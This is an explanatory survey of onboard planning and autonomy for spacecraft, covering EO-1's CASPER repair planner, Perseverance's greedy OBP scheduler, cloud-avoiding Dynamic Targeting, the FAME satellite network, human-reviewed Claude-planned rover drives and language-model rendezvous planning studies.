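Rabideau and colleagues tested the method on a workstation, using 300 sets of 300 random goals based on EO-1's operations and another 300 sets based on invented spacecraft. The method scored the same as or slightly below a program that tried every possible order for goals of equal priority, and much better than one that took goals in order of start time. In the EO-1 problems, nearly all the goals competed for the same file storage, and the time needed to add a goal grew roughly with the square of the number of goals.

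The method is fast partly because there is a lot it cannot do, such as move an observation to a later pass. Rabideau and colleagues accepted these limits because spacecraft engineers tend to prefer software they can predict, and EO-1's scientists were most comfortable with a simple ranking.

But strict ranking makes false detections more harmful, because one goal with priority 3 can displace any number of goals with priority 2. If a falsely detected eruption gets the top priority and needs most of the remaining storage, the satellite could lose five images that people wanted and store one that nobody needs.

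### Software that has chosen targets in flight

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets the Curiosity rover pick a rock to study before its team has seen where the latest drive ended. Since May 2016, AEGIS has chosen targets for ChemCam, an instrument that fires a laser at a rock and analyses the light from the resulting vapour.

After a drive, AEGIS takes a picture with the navigation camera and looks for closed outlines that could be rocks. It measures properties such as each rock's size, shape and brightness, ranks the rocks by criteria the scientists have set, and points ChemCam at the best match. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that this took tens to hundreds of seconds. Over 2.5 km of driving through new terrain, AEGIS chose the type of material the scientists most wanted more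 than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without it.

People still decide when AEGIS runs and set aside the time and energy for it. If AEGIS chooses a poor target, the result is usually no worse than a measurement of a less interesting rock. Its goal generation is narrower than ASE's because it chooses targets for observations people have already planned and does not add new ones.

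**Dynamic Targeting.** ASE could follow up an image only on a later pass. JPL's Dynamic Targeting is designed to respond during the same pass, before the satellite has flown over the target. JPL first tested it in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite. The company Open Cosmos built and operates the satellite, and Ubotica supplied its AI processor.

The first tests were about avoiding clouds, which can block a satellite's view of the ground up to two-thirds of the time, according to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). CogniSAT-6 has no separate camera for looking ahead, so the whole satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground about 500 km in front of it. It travels at 7.5 km a second, which leaves 60 to 90 seconds to do the following:

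1. The camera transfers 3 of its 32 spectral bands to the processor. Transferring all of them would take too long.
2. A neural network marks the cloudy pixels.
3. The software averages the result along the direction of flight, which gives a cloud score for each position from left to right.
4. It finds the clearest stretch that is as wide as the camera's view, and looks up how far the satellite must roll to photograph it.
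5. The satellite takes the picture as it passes over. If the scene is too cloudy, it cancels the picture and saves the storage for another target.

The satellite starts tilting back before the analysis is finished, because the turn alone takes 60 to 70 seconds. The calculation that converts the picture into a roll angle must finish within 6 seconds. The angle must allow for the Earth's rotation, which carries the target up to 42 km sideways in 90 seconds.

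By 29 August 2025, JPL had run eight flight tests. In the early ones, the steep viewing angle kept the colour bands from lining up, which caused problems for classifiers that compared them. The team switched to a classifier that needed only one broad band. The tests show that a small satellite can complete the whole sequence in time, but eight runs are too few to establish how often it would choose badly.

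In these tests, the software adjusted or cancelled pictures that people had already planned. Searching for storms, fires and eruptions would be closer to generating goals as ASE does. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) found that Dynamic Targeting could make measurements of volcanic plumes far more useful if the classifiers were good. It notes that few satellites have sensors that can change direction quickly enough.

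Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite, which measures greenhouse gases, already uses the method routinely to point an instrument away from clouds. SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) reports a newer application, in which Ubotica's software ran on board a satellite and scheduled its work to monitor activity at sea.

In JPL's Federated Autonomous Measurement (FAME) project, a detection by one satellite can become a goal for another. For example, a satellite with a wide view might spot a possible fire, and a second satellite with a sharper camera could then photograph it. Satellites in the project can exchange short messages through a communications network in orbit, so they do not have to wait until they pass over a ground station.

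The satellites belong to different operators, and no central planner controls them all. When a user or an automatic alert requests an observation, scheduling software negotiates with the operators' own schedulers to find a satellite that can make it. If that satellite fails to deliver the observation, perhaps because of cloud or a more urgent task, the software sends a replacement request.

Many of the satellites are poorly equipped to detect heat because, according to JPL, most detect only visible light and a few detect slightly into the infrared. Plants reflect much more near-infrared light than red light, and a detector without longer wavelengths can register this contrast as the glow of a fire. In FAME, this mistake could also send a second satellite to the wrong place.

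JPL planned to have FAME running on 7 spacecraft by spring 2026 and 20 by late 2027, and hoped to reach 60 by summer 2028. *Ubotica and Open Cosmos collaborate with NASA JPL to demonstrate autonomous intelligent satellite network* (Byrne, 2026) announced in April that two Open Cosmos satellites would take part. Loft Orbital, another operator, said that demonstrations on its satellites would begin in June 2026 and would include one satellite tasking another in response to a detection, without help from the ground. These are plans, so they provide no evidence yet of how well FAME works.

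### When a detection is worth acting on

Whether software should act on a doubtful detection depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Let p be the probability that the event is real. If acting on a real event gains B, and acting on a false one loses C, the average result of acting is:

pB − (1 − p)C

Doing nothing gains and loses nothing, so acting is worthwhile only if this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives the rule:

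act only if p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a follow-up image gains 10 units if the eruption is real and loses 2 if it is false. The threshold for taking the image is then a 2/12, or 17%, chance that the eruption is real. In the earlier example of rare events, only 16% of the detector's triggers were real. Acting on all 590 triggers would gain 950 units from the 95 real events and lose 990 on the 495 false ones, for a net loss of 40. If the software waited for an independent second detector to agree, it would act on about 90 real events and 25 false ones, for a net gain of about 850.

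B and C also depend on what else the spacecraft could be doing. If the follow-up image displaces another one worth 4 units, the spacecraft loses those 4 units whether or not the eruption is real, so B falls to 6, C rises to 6, and the threshold goes up to 50%.

The rule works reasonably well for images because the losses are small and engineers can estimate them. It becomes unsafe when a wrong response could destroy the spacecraft.

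EO-1 cost more than $100 million. If each unit in the example is worth $1,000, losing a $100 million spacecraft costs 100,000 units. The table shows how the threshold changes with the chance that acting on one false event destroys the spacecraft, with B kept at 10.

| Chance of losing the spacecraft | C | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 55% |
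| 1 in 1,000 | 102 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,002 | 99% |

Engineers rarely know, to within a factor of 100, how likely a spacecraft is to be lost if it acts on a false event. Even if a spacecraft had acted on 1,000 false events and survived them all, the risk could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The threshold for acting could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 97%. Software that used 17% might take a disastrous risk even though it followed its rule exactly.

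The rule also relies on averages. That works when the worst outcome is a wasted image, because later images can make up for it, but not when a bad decision could destroy the spacecraft. Chien and colleagues point out that replacing a planetary mission can take years, partly because the planets have to be in the right positions for a launch.

Ignoring an event can also be dangerous. If a heater really has failed, a fuel line might freeze. In that case B includes the value of saving the spacecraft, and the threshold depends on the ratio of two large numbers that nobody knows well.

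For this reason, engineers also limit dangerous actions with constraints that no goal can override, however likely the event or valuable the result. ASE could request another image of Etna on fairly weak evidence because CASPER still had to find a plan that kept the satellite within its limits.

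## How a new plan is computed on board

A new goal, such as another image of Etna, rarely fits into a plan that already uses most of a spacecraft's time, power and storage. The planner has to rearrange the plan until it satisfies every constraint again. It must do the same when a drive runs long or the battery holds less charge than expected.

CASPER, the planner on EO-1, kept the existing plan and fixed its problems one at a time, whereas OBP, the planner on Perseverance, schedules all the remaining activities again in order of priority. Both rely on timelines, which are predictions of how a resource or state, such as battery charge or the position of an instrument cover, will change during the plan.

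### CASPER's iterative repair

CASPER used a technique called iterative repair. It looked for conflicts, which are places where the plan would break a constraint, and removed them in a loop. In the version that Chien and colleagues describe for EO-1, the loop ran roughly as follows:

1. Use the timelines to find the conflicts in the plan.
2. Choose one conflict.
3. Choose a type of repair, and the activity to apply it to.
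4. Change the plan and update the timelines.
5. If any conflicts remain, return to step 2.

CASPER had five types of repair:

- It could move an activity to another time.
- It could add an activity. If storage was about to run out, for example, a transmission to the ground would free some.
- It could delete an activity.
- It could expand an activity into its parts. "Use the instrument" might become "switch it on" and "switch it off", with a limit on the time between them.
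- It could abstract an activity, which means replacing the detailed parts with the single activity they came from.

Chien and colleagues illustrate this with two observations, Act-1 and Act-2, which overlap and together need more power than the satellite has. Suppose 100 watts are available, Act-1 needs 60 and Act-2 needs 50. While they overlap, the plan requires 110 watts, so CASPER records a conflict for that period. Deleting either observation would remove the conflict, but CASPER would have to choose which one. Moving Act-2 until after Act-1 would keep both. However, the satellite can photograph a place only while passing over it, and the new time might clash with a transmission, which would create another conflict to repair.

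CASPER made these choices using weighted rules of thumb. It searched by changing its existing plan, so it could miss a better plan that differed in many places. This kind of search may also fail to find a valid plan when one exists, because each repair can create new conflicts. ASE's telemetry therefore included the number of conflicts before and after each repair, which let engineers check whether the repairs were helping.

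The main advantage of repair is that it leaves most of the plan intact. If a new image of Etna conflicts with one other observation on Tuesday, CASPER does not need to change Wednesday's work.

The same loop handled unexpected telemetry. EO-1's instruments often recorded several seconds longer than planned, which used extra storage. CASPER compared the measured free space with its prediction and corrected the timeline. If a later observation no longer fitted, the corrected timeline showed a conflict, which CASPER repaired. A false reading would also have started the loop, so CASPER could have deleted a wanted observation to fix a shortage that did not exist.

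### Fitting a week of work into a small computer

CASPER had to do all this with a small share of EO-1's processor, which gave it at most a five-hundredth of the speed of a desktop computer of the time. Memory was an even tighter limit. A week on EO-1 included about 100 observations and 50 contacts with the ground. CASPER expanded each observation into about 78 activities, so the observations alone came to about 7,800. Planning a full week at that level of detail would have needed about 224 megabytes of working memory, and CASPER had 32.

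CASPER therefore planned the whole week in outline, treating each observation as a single block, and expanded an observation into its individual steps only as its time approached, typically about six hours ahead. This needed around 16 megabytes. CASPER also deleted finished activities to free memory. Planning the details in stages spread the work more evenly over the week, so the processor never had to plan all 100 observations at once.

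The outline did not account for every way the commands for different observations could interfere. An observation could therefore be in the plan for days before CASPER expanded it and found that it conflicted with something else. By then only a few hours might be left to find another time, and a satellite that has to wait a day or two for its next pass may lose the image.

CASPER ran for years despite these limits. ASE began as a six-month demonstration, then became EO-1's main operations system and flew for more than a dozen years (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022, *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*). CASPER also flew for about 14 months on IPEX, a small satellite that tested rapid onboard image processing.

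### OBP's greedy scheduling

OBP uses a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice available at each step and does not reconsider it. Like the goal-selection method of Rabideau and colleagues, it considers the highest priorities first and leaves out whatever doesn't fit, but it also has to find a time for each activity. Once OBP has placed an activity, it will not move or delete that activity to make room for another during the same scheduling cycle.

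To place an activity, OBP starts with the period in which operators have said it may run, then removes every start time that would break a constraint. Take a photograph that needs 15 minutes and may start between 10:00 and 15:00 (the times here are invented):

1. The photograph has to follow a drive, which ends at 12:00. That leaves starts from 12:00 to 15:00.
2. Other equipment will be using most of the available power from 12:30 to 13:15. The photograph must finish before this period or start after it, so it can start between 12:00 and 12:15, or from 13:15 onwards.
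3. The motors that point the camera need 20 minutes of heating first. The rover cannot spare power for the heater during the drive or between 12:30 and 13:15. That rules out the early slot, and the first possible start is now 13:35.
4. The rover must be awake for the photograph, and the battery must have enough charge. If both conditions hold, OBP adds the photograph, its heating and any extra waking time to the schedule.

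OBP then updates the timelines, and the next activity has to fit around what is already there.

**Energy.** OBP has to check two different limits. One is peak power, the total number of watts the rover can use at any moment. When an activity ends, that power becomes available again. The other is the charge in the battery, which an activity uses up. For any period in which power stays constant, the calculation is:

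charge at the end = charge at the start + (power supplied − power used) × hours

Suppose the battery holds 900 watt-hours (Wh) and the rover's generator supplies 100 watts. Staying awake uses 200 watts, and driving uses another 150. A two-hour drive would leave 900 + (100 − 350) × 2 = 400 Wh. If operators have set a minimum of 500 Wh, the rover cannot start the drive now. But if it uses only 20 watts asleep, sleeping for two hours first would add 160 Wh, and the same drive would leave 560 Wh.

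This is why OBP has to plan sleep along with everything else. It also has to consider an activity's effects after the activity ends. Operators can set a minimum battery charge for the end of the plan, so a morning drive may be unacceptable because it would leave the battery too low that evening.

The calculation starts from an estimate of the battery's present charge, which another part of the flight software supplies. If that estimate is 100 Wh too high, the predicted charge will be about 100 Wh too high throughout the timeline.

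*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) calls heating by far the most complicated part of the software. A motor takes longer to warm up in the early morning than at noon, so the heating an activity needs depends on when it runs. It also depends on the other activities, because two that use the same motors close together can share one period of heating. OBP simplifies the problem by treating the temperature as constant within short intervals (10 minutes, according to Parjan and Gaines).

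### When OBP replans

OBP starts a new scheduling cycle in any of these situations:

- A plan begins.
- The rover wakes up.
- An activity fails, or the software stops it before it finishes.
- An activity ends much earlier or later than scheduled.
- An activity has waited so long past its start time that the software cancels that start.
- A timer runs out. While the rover is awake, this happens about once an hour.

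The plan controller, which runs about once a second, handles smaller deviations by making small changes without a new schedule. Building a new schedule can take tens of seconds, but operators expect activities to start and stop within a couple of seconds of their scheduled times. If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller can start it early (a "pull"). If an activity isn't ready, perhaps because a motor is still too cold, the controller can delay it (a "push"). If the delay grows too long, the controller cancels that start (a "veto"), and the planner looks for another time.

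Being able to move activities helps only if their start times are flexible. If a heated activity has to start within a narrow period, the extra heating needed on an unusually cold morning could make it miss that period. Chien writes that when a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the planning tool on the ground adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. This gives the heaters more time but uses energy. Operators can also protect an activity by setting a cutoff for the one before it. For instance, if a drive has to begin by 14:00, they can require the previous set of images to stop in time.

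**The commit window.** The rover keeps working while OBP builds a schedule. If a cycle starts at 12:00:00 and takes 20 seconds, a photograph the new schedule sets for 12:00:10 is already late when the schedule is ready.

OBP avoids this with a commit window, a short period starting from the present in which it cannot schedule any new activity to start. If the window is 60 seconds, the cycle that begins at 12:00:00 can schedule new starts only from 12:01:00. Activities already due to start before then are committed, so the planner does not change them, and the plan controller determines whether they are ready to begin.

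If the window is too short, the planner may not finish in time, but if it is too long, the rover may sit idle after an activity ends early, even though the planner has finished. JPL developed a model that predicted how long each cycle would take, so that the window could vary. The model worked, but JPL decided that the benefit did not justify making the flight software more complicated and harder to test, so OBP flew with a fixed window. If the planner finishes early, the plan controller can recover some of the spare time by starting the next activity sooner.

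### How an early finish can remove an activity

Greedy scheduling can produce surprising results. Suppose the rover has 100 Wh for four activities, and energy is the only constraint. In order of priority, A needs 50 Wh, B needs 40, C needs 30 and D needs 10.

OBP places A, which leaves 50 Wh, and then B, which leaves 10 Wh. C doesn't fit, so OBP skips it. D needs exactly 10 Wh, so OBP adds it. The first plan is A, B and D.

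The rover carries out A, which uses only 30 Wh. OBP now has 70 Wh for the other three. It schedules B, which leaves 30 Wh, and this time C fits and uses all of it. D loses its place in the schedule because A used 20 Wh less than planned.

The table shows the new plan for other amounts of energy that A might use.

| Energy A uses | Energy left | New plan | Left unused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 Wh | 70 Wh | B and C | 0 Wh |
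| 40 Wh | 60 Wh | B and D | 10 Wh |
| 50 Wh, as predicted | 50 Wh | B and D | 0 Wh |
| 55 Wh | 45 Wh | B | 5 Wh |
| 65 Wh | 35 Wh | C | 5 Wh |
| 80 Wh | 20 Wh | D | 10 Wh |

The plan includes D if A uses 50 Wh, excludes it at 55 Wh and includes it again at 80 Wh. C was not in the first plan, but it is added if A uses much less or much more energy than predicted. Someone who checked only the expected case (50 Wh) and the worst case (80 Wh) would find D in both plans and might wrongly conclude that it was safe from being dropped.

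Every row follows the operators' priorities correctly. If C really matters more than D, replacing D with C improves the plan. But it causes problems if people have treated D's place in the first plan as guaranteed, for example by preparing the next day's plan on the assumption that D's data would arrive.

Operators who want to protect D can rank it above C. The first plan is still A, B and D, but now D also stays in the plan if A uses only 30 Wh. In that case, C no longer fits and 20 Wh go unused.

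The commit window can also change the result. Suppose D is about to start when A's early finish triggers a new cycle. D is committed, so OBP must reserve 10 of the 70 Wh for it. B takes another 40, and the remaining 20 are not enough for C. The rover therefore carries out B and D, whereas if D had been due an hour later, it would have carried out B and C. To predict what the rover will do, operators need to know how much energy will become available and when.

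A real plan has more activities than this example, along with heating, sleep and deadlines. Gaines and colleagues wrote in 2022 that setting priorities could be quite challenging because a plan can unfold in so many ways. They described a prototype tool that simulated a plan many times with different activity durations, to show operators what might happen and help them choose priorities. In the example, operators using such a tool would see that D's place depends on how much energy A uses.

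### Why OBP does not look for the best schedule

If A uses 60 Wh, OBP has 40 Wh left and allocates all of it to B. C and D together also need exactly 40 Wh. If the scientists prefer C and D to B alone, OBP's plan is wrong. A planner that can backtrack could remove B, try C and D, and compare the results.

OBP doesn't do this mainly because it would take too much computing time. With 20 activities, there are about a million combinations to include or leave out. Even at a hundredth of a second each, checking them all would take nearly three hours, without considering the order in which the activities should run. Better search methods skip most of the combinations, but their running time can be hard to predict.

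Perseverance's processor is slow, too. *Onboard Scheduling and Execution for an Autonomous Europa Lander Mission* reports that a 2016 desktop chip was more than 1,000 times faster. About 90 other software tasks share the processor, some of them critical to the rover's safety. OBP's planner runs at medium priority, so more urgent tasks can interrupt it, but it can delay the software that finds a safe route during a drive. JPL accepted this because the plan controller handles small deviations, so full scheduling cycles are fairly infrequent.

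A simple algorithm is also easier to analyse. JPL's engineers worked out that OBP's running time grows, at worst, with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities could make it take about eight times as long. They also proved that every scheduling cycle ends. One early version calculated heating times iteratively. The engineers replaced this calculation with a table of heating times, which always takes the same short time to consult. With the table and the fixed commit window, they gave up some efficiency so that they could establish how the software would behave before the rover used it.

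Anyone who knows OBP's inputs can therefore follow its choices step by step. Operators still can't know in advance what the rover will do tomorrow, because they don't know what those inputs will be. In the energy example, they could explain exactly why D had dropped out, but they could not have known the night before that A would use only 30 Wh.

### OBP's record on Mars

By 25 September 2025, OBP had run 384 plans covering 656 sols, according to Chien. It had completed 10,688 scheduling cycles, about 16 per sol, and executed 11,864 activities that people had requested. Under its control, the rover had driven 17.4 km, taken more than 105,000 images and collected eight rock cores. One core came from Cheyava Falls, a rock with features that might be signs of ancient microbial life. By December, OBP had run more than 400 plans covering more than 700 sols, and Chien still put the average at 16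 revisions a day.

Gaines reports that in the first year a scheduling cycle took 6 seconds on average and OBP executed more than 22,000 activities. People had requested about 7,000 of these. The rest were supporting activities, such as heating or waking up, roughly two for each requested one. Five anomaly reports involved flaws in OBP's software. In two of these cases the mission lost an activity, once because OBP failed to schedule it and once because OBP rejected a plan file that the team had activated in an unusual way. Neither problem stopped operators from using OBP for the next plan. By September 2025, no anomaly had forced them to return to master sequences.

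These figures show that OBP is reliable, but they don't measure how much it has added to the mission. The most direct evidence of its contribution comes from the ways it can use energy the rover has saved.

The first release mostly let the rover finish early and go to sleep, which saved energy for later sols. But the battery can hold only so much, and a full battery cannot store any more savings. The designers therefore planned three ways to use spare energy on the same sol:

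- Optional activities run only if there are enough resources for them.
- Expanding activities continue until they reach a limit. A drive, for instance, can go on until a set time or until the battery falls to a set level.
- Switch groups offer several versions of one activity. OBP might take a large panorama if there is enough energy and a small one if there isn't.

From sol 1319, in late 2024, until the autumn of 2025, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully. They added about 7.7% to the number of activities that operators had scheduled directly. Chien calls this an informal analysis, and it has no comparison group. Operators chose which activities to make optional and may have picked ones that were likely to fit. Some might also have fit into an ordinary plan. But these activities ran on energy that the old format would often have left unused, so at least part of the 7.7% is probably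 a real gain.

OBP also allows longer drives. Gaines credits it with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in the first year, including 75 metres on one drive. It has also improved some measurements. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic molecules and minerals, works best within a certain temperature range. Master sequences often overheated it because operators allowed for colder weather than occurred. OBP can start the heating later on a warm day, which gives better data and saves energy.

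Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported in October that a paper had found an increase of more than 10% in the rover's science productivity. The significance of that figure depends on how productivity is measured. Counting extra activities would leave out what Chien considers OBP's more valuable contribution, finishing long campaigns in fewer sols. The rover has more charge left at the end of each sol, so it needs fewer days of rest to recharge, and the scientists reach the next rock sooner. Counting sols per campaign would include that benefit, but the count would also depend on the terrain and on what the scientists chose to study, so it would be difficult to compare fairly with the years before OBP.

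### State machines and layered planners

Many spacecraft respond to telemetry with a state machine, which has a fixed set of modes and rules for switching between them, instead of computing a plan. A simple satellite might have observe, transmit and charge modes. It could switch to charging when its battery falls below 40%, return to observing above 80%, and transmit when its storage is nearly full and a ground station is in view. The gap between 40% and 80% stops it from switching between charging and observing every few minutes.

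State machines are fast and easy to check. Three modes allow at most six switches, and engineers can test all of them. But a state machine of this kind doesn't look ahead. With its battery at 41%, the satellite would begin an observation that would drain the battery to 30%, whereas CASPER or OBP would have predicted the shortage on a timeline and rejected the observation. Engineers can add rules for such cases, but the number of possible switches grows quickly with the number of modes, and ten modes allow up to 90.

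For this reason, spacecraft that plan ahead generally combine a slow planner with a faster component, such as the executives on EO-1 and in Remote Agent. Remote Agent's planner produced a complete plan for one period and then another for the next, whereas CASPER could keep modifying a plan as goals and conditions changed, according to *AI for Science in Space* (2026). Remote Agent ran on Deep Space 1 for two periods totalling about 48 hours.

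JPL has since developed MEXEC, which combines planning and execution in a single system and uses the same timeline software as OBP. According to Gaines, its planned uses include CADRE, a team of small lunar rovers, and FAME, the network of satellites that pass detections to one another.

Combining the two speeds creates a problem because the fast layer can change something that the slow layer's plan depends on. Suppose the plan controller on Perseverance delays an activity by ten minutes to let a motor warm up. The delay may be harmless, or it may push a later drive past its deadline. The controller cannot rearrange the rest of the sol, so it can only keep delaying activities until one has waited too long. The planner must then find a new schedule with less time left.

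## Neural networks and language models as planners

CASPER and OBP work from a description of the spacecraft and its limits that engineers wrote by hand. A neural network can propose a plan without such a description because it learns from examples or by trial and error in a simulator. A language model, a neural network trained mainly on large amounts of text, can work from a request in plain English.

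The proposal is not guaranteed to be valid. When CASPER finishes with no conflicts, the plan obeys every constraint in its model. A language model can write a plan that looks just as orderly but would drain the battery halfway through. A simulator, an optimiser or a person therefore has to check the plan separately.

### Claude's routes for Perseverance

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove routes planned mostly by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic that can also analyse images. These were the first drives on another world planned by AI, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude ran on Earth, and engineers reviewed the routes before sending them to the rover. Claude could not change a route once the drive had begun.

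Human planners normally do this job. They study images and slope data, then mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. These are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Between waypoints, the rover's own navigation software, AutoNav, steers around obstacles. AutoNav has data only on terrain within the rover's view and cannot plan far ahead, so poorly chosen waypoints can lead the rover onto hazardous terrain. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

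The account in Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, together with JPL's, gives these steps:

1. JPL's engineers supplied Claude with data and experience from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude analysed pictures from HiRISE, a camera on a satellite orbiting Mars, and slope data from digital elevation models. It picked out bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples.
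3. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path, criticised the result and revised the waypoints.
4. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that NASA developed for its earlier Mars rovers.
5. Engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables.
6. Engineers reviewed the routes, made some changes and sent them to Mars.

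Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

Anthropic describes the engineers' changes as minor. One was in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers split the route more precisely there. JPL writes that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with this unless JPL means only the orbital data.

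JPL's description of the route as having no input from human route planners is too strong for the second drive. A map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that the rover's drivers set the first stretch, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead. The map also shows "keep-in zones", the only areas in which AutoNav may choose a path. AutoNav still had decisions to make within these zones, and an animation in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover comparing several possible paths from moment to moment.

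The two drives show that a language model can produce routes that experienced drivers will accept with small changes. They provide very little evidence about how often such a route would be dangerous if nobody reviewed it. Even a planner whose routes failed three times out of four would produce two good ones in a row about 6% of the time, and on these drives both the drivers and AutoNav could correct mistakes.

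JPL says the simulation was meant to make sure that the commands were compatible with the flight software, so its 500,000 variables do not amount to 500,000 tests of the route. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards, but a simulator can predict a hazard only if its terrain data include it.

The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time, but nobody has published a measurement. AI-planned routes do not appear to have become routine. The two drives make up about 1% of the 45.2 km that Perseverance had covered by 11 October 2026, and JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described rover planners on Earth as choosing the waypoints.

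### Language models for spacecraft rendezvous

In a rendezvous, one spacecraft approaches another, perhaps to inspect or refuel it. Engineers have to turn a general request, such as "approach slowly, circle it twice and leave", into exact positions, times and limits. Three Stanford University research projects in 2026 used a language model for part of this work. All three ran only in simulation, and each used a separate program, a trajectory optimiser, to calculate the spacecraft's movements.

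The optimiser looks for the series of engine burns with the smallest total change in velocity, which roughly means the least fuel:

minimise ‖Δv₁‖ + ‖Δv₂‖ + … + ‖Δvₙ‖

The solution has to obey the laws of orbital motion and stay outside a keep-out zone around the target. A round keep-out zone makes the problem difficult, because the spacecraft could go around either side. The optimiser therefore starts from a rough guess and temporarily replaces the round boundary with a flat one. Suppose the zone has a radius of 50 metres and the guess puts the spacecraft 60 metres east of the target. The rule "stay at least 50 metres away" becomes "stay at least 50 metres to the east", which is stricter but much easier to handle. The optimiser solves this simpler problem, uses the answer to set new flat boundaries, and repeats until the answer barely changes.

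*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only to read the operator's command. In one example, the operator asks the spacecraft to drift towards the target, spend one orbit near it and then withdraw, all within five orbits, with fuel taking priority over good views. The language model records these requirements in a structured form and leaves everything else blank. Conventional software then uses a hand-built map of manoeuvres to list the allowed ways to fill the blanks. A small neural network predicts which options will work and how well each suits the operator's priorities. In this example, the software chooses 2.5 orbits for the approach and 1.5 for the withdrawal, and an optimiser calculates the trajectory. The later stages cannot change what the operator specified.

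The researchers tested this on 300 commands that a program generated from templates, so they knew the right form for each. The table shows how often each reader filled in the whole form correctly.

| Reader | Commands used in development | New missions, same style | New missions, terse radio style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, a large model | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | 75% | 78% | 70% |
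| Ministral3-8B, a small model | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Hand-written rules | 92% | 92% | 57% |

The hand-written rules beat both small models until the style of the commands changed. The small models are more likely than larger ones to run on board, but even they needed about 10 gigabytes of memory, roughly 300 times what CASPER had.

A checking program can catch some of the mistakes. When it sent faulty forms back to Qwen3.5-9B for correction, the model's score rose from 75% to 88% with up to two corrections, and allowing five brought no further gain. Most of the remaining errors were valid forms that did not match the command's meaning. For example, if the operator ranks fuel first but the form ranks good views first, the form breaks no rule, and the optimiser will calculate a safe trajectory for it. With the hand-written rules and the radio-style commands, 60% of commands led to a trajectory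 that did what the command asked, and another 25% led to a safe trajectory that did not.

The optimiser either finds a trajectory that meets the safety constraints or fails, so its failure rate is the closest figure here to a rate of constraint violations. In one test, it succeeded in 97 of 100 scenarios. One constraint covers engine failure. If the spacecraft loses control after a burn, it must drift for a full orbit without entering the keep-out zone. The optimiser checks this at 50 points in the orbit.

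In *Intent-aligned Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance via Reasoning Models*, Takubo and D'Amico (2026) give the language model more to decide. It receives the situation and a ranking of four priorities (fuel, time, observation and safety margin), then chooses the sequence of manoeuvres and explains its choice in a sentence. A second network places the waypoints, and the optimiser computes the trajectory. In 500 simulated scenarios, the spacecraft could in principle follow every sequence the model chose, and the optimiser found a safe trajectory for 90.2% of them.

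The language model contributed little to that 90.2%. Randomly chosen sequences did about as well (91.6%) with the same waypoint network, but the language model's figure fell to 65.2% when a simple rule replaced that network. The language model did help with following the priorities. Its trajectory beat three alternatives on both of the top two priorities in 18% of scenarios, compared with 13% for random sequences. Its explanations named both of those priorities in only 52.4% of cases and one of them in the rest, although the training examples also sometimes mentioned only one.

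*PLUTO* (Brosius, Takubo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has the language model write the constraints as program code, so the system can handle a requirement that no engineer has prepared for. It produced a trajectory for all 50 requests in the test, and 47 of the trajectories (94%) met both the numerical limits and the intention behind the request. The two are checked separately because the language model can write the wrong constraint. For example, an operator might want the spacecraft to stay 100 metres away until an inspection begins, but the model writes a constraint that expires an hour too early. The optimiser will satisfy the constraint as written and the trajectory will pass a numerical check, but the spacecraft will get too close. Someone has to compare the trajectory with the original request to catch the error, which is why PLUTO displays the two together.

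Making a trajectory safer can also make it follow the command less closely. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) describes an earlier system from the same group, which used a trained network to turn a written command into the optimiser's first guess. A simpler method that moved between waypoints rarely stayed safe in a strict test with imperfect engine burns, even when every waypoint was safe in itself. The trained system reduced safety violations for all six kinds of manoeuvre. It still followed the command for five of them, though for two of those five it reduced violations by less. For the sixth, the safer trajectories matched the command less often.

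### Schedulers that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning does without both written commands and examples of good plans. A network controls a simulated satellite. At each step it receives the satellite's state, such as its battery charge, free storage and the targets coming into view, and picks the next activity. The simulator works out the result and returns a reward, r. Over many simulated days, the training program adjusts the network to increase the total:

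r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, an image ten decisions away is worth about 35% of an image now. The trained network is called a policy. Most of the computing happens before launch, and the policy can then choose an activity on board without searching through alternatives.

Engineers still have to model the battery, storage and orbit for the simulator used to train the policy, but this model runs on the ground instead of on the spacecraft. If the model is wrong, the policy learns behavior suited to the simulated satellite rather than the real one.

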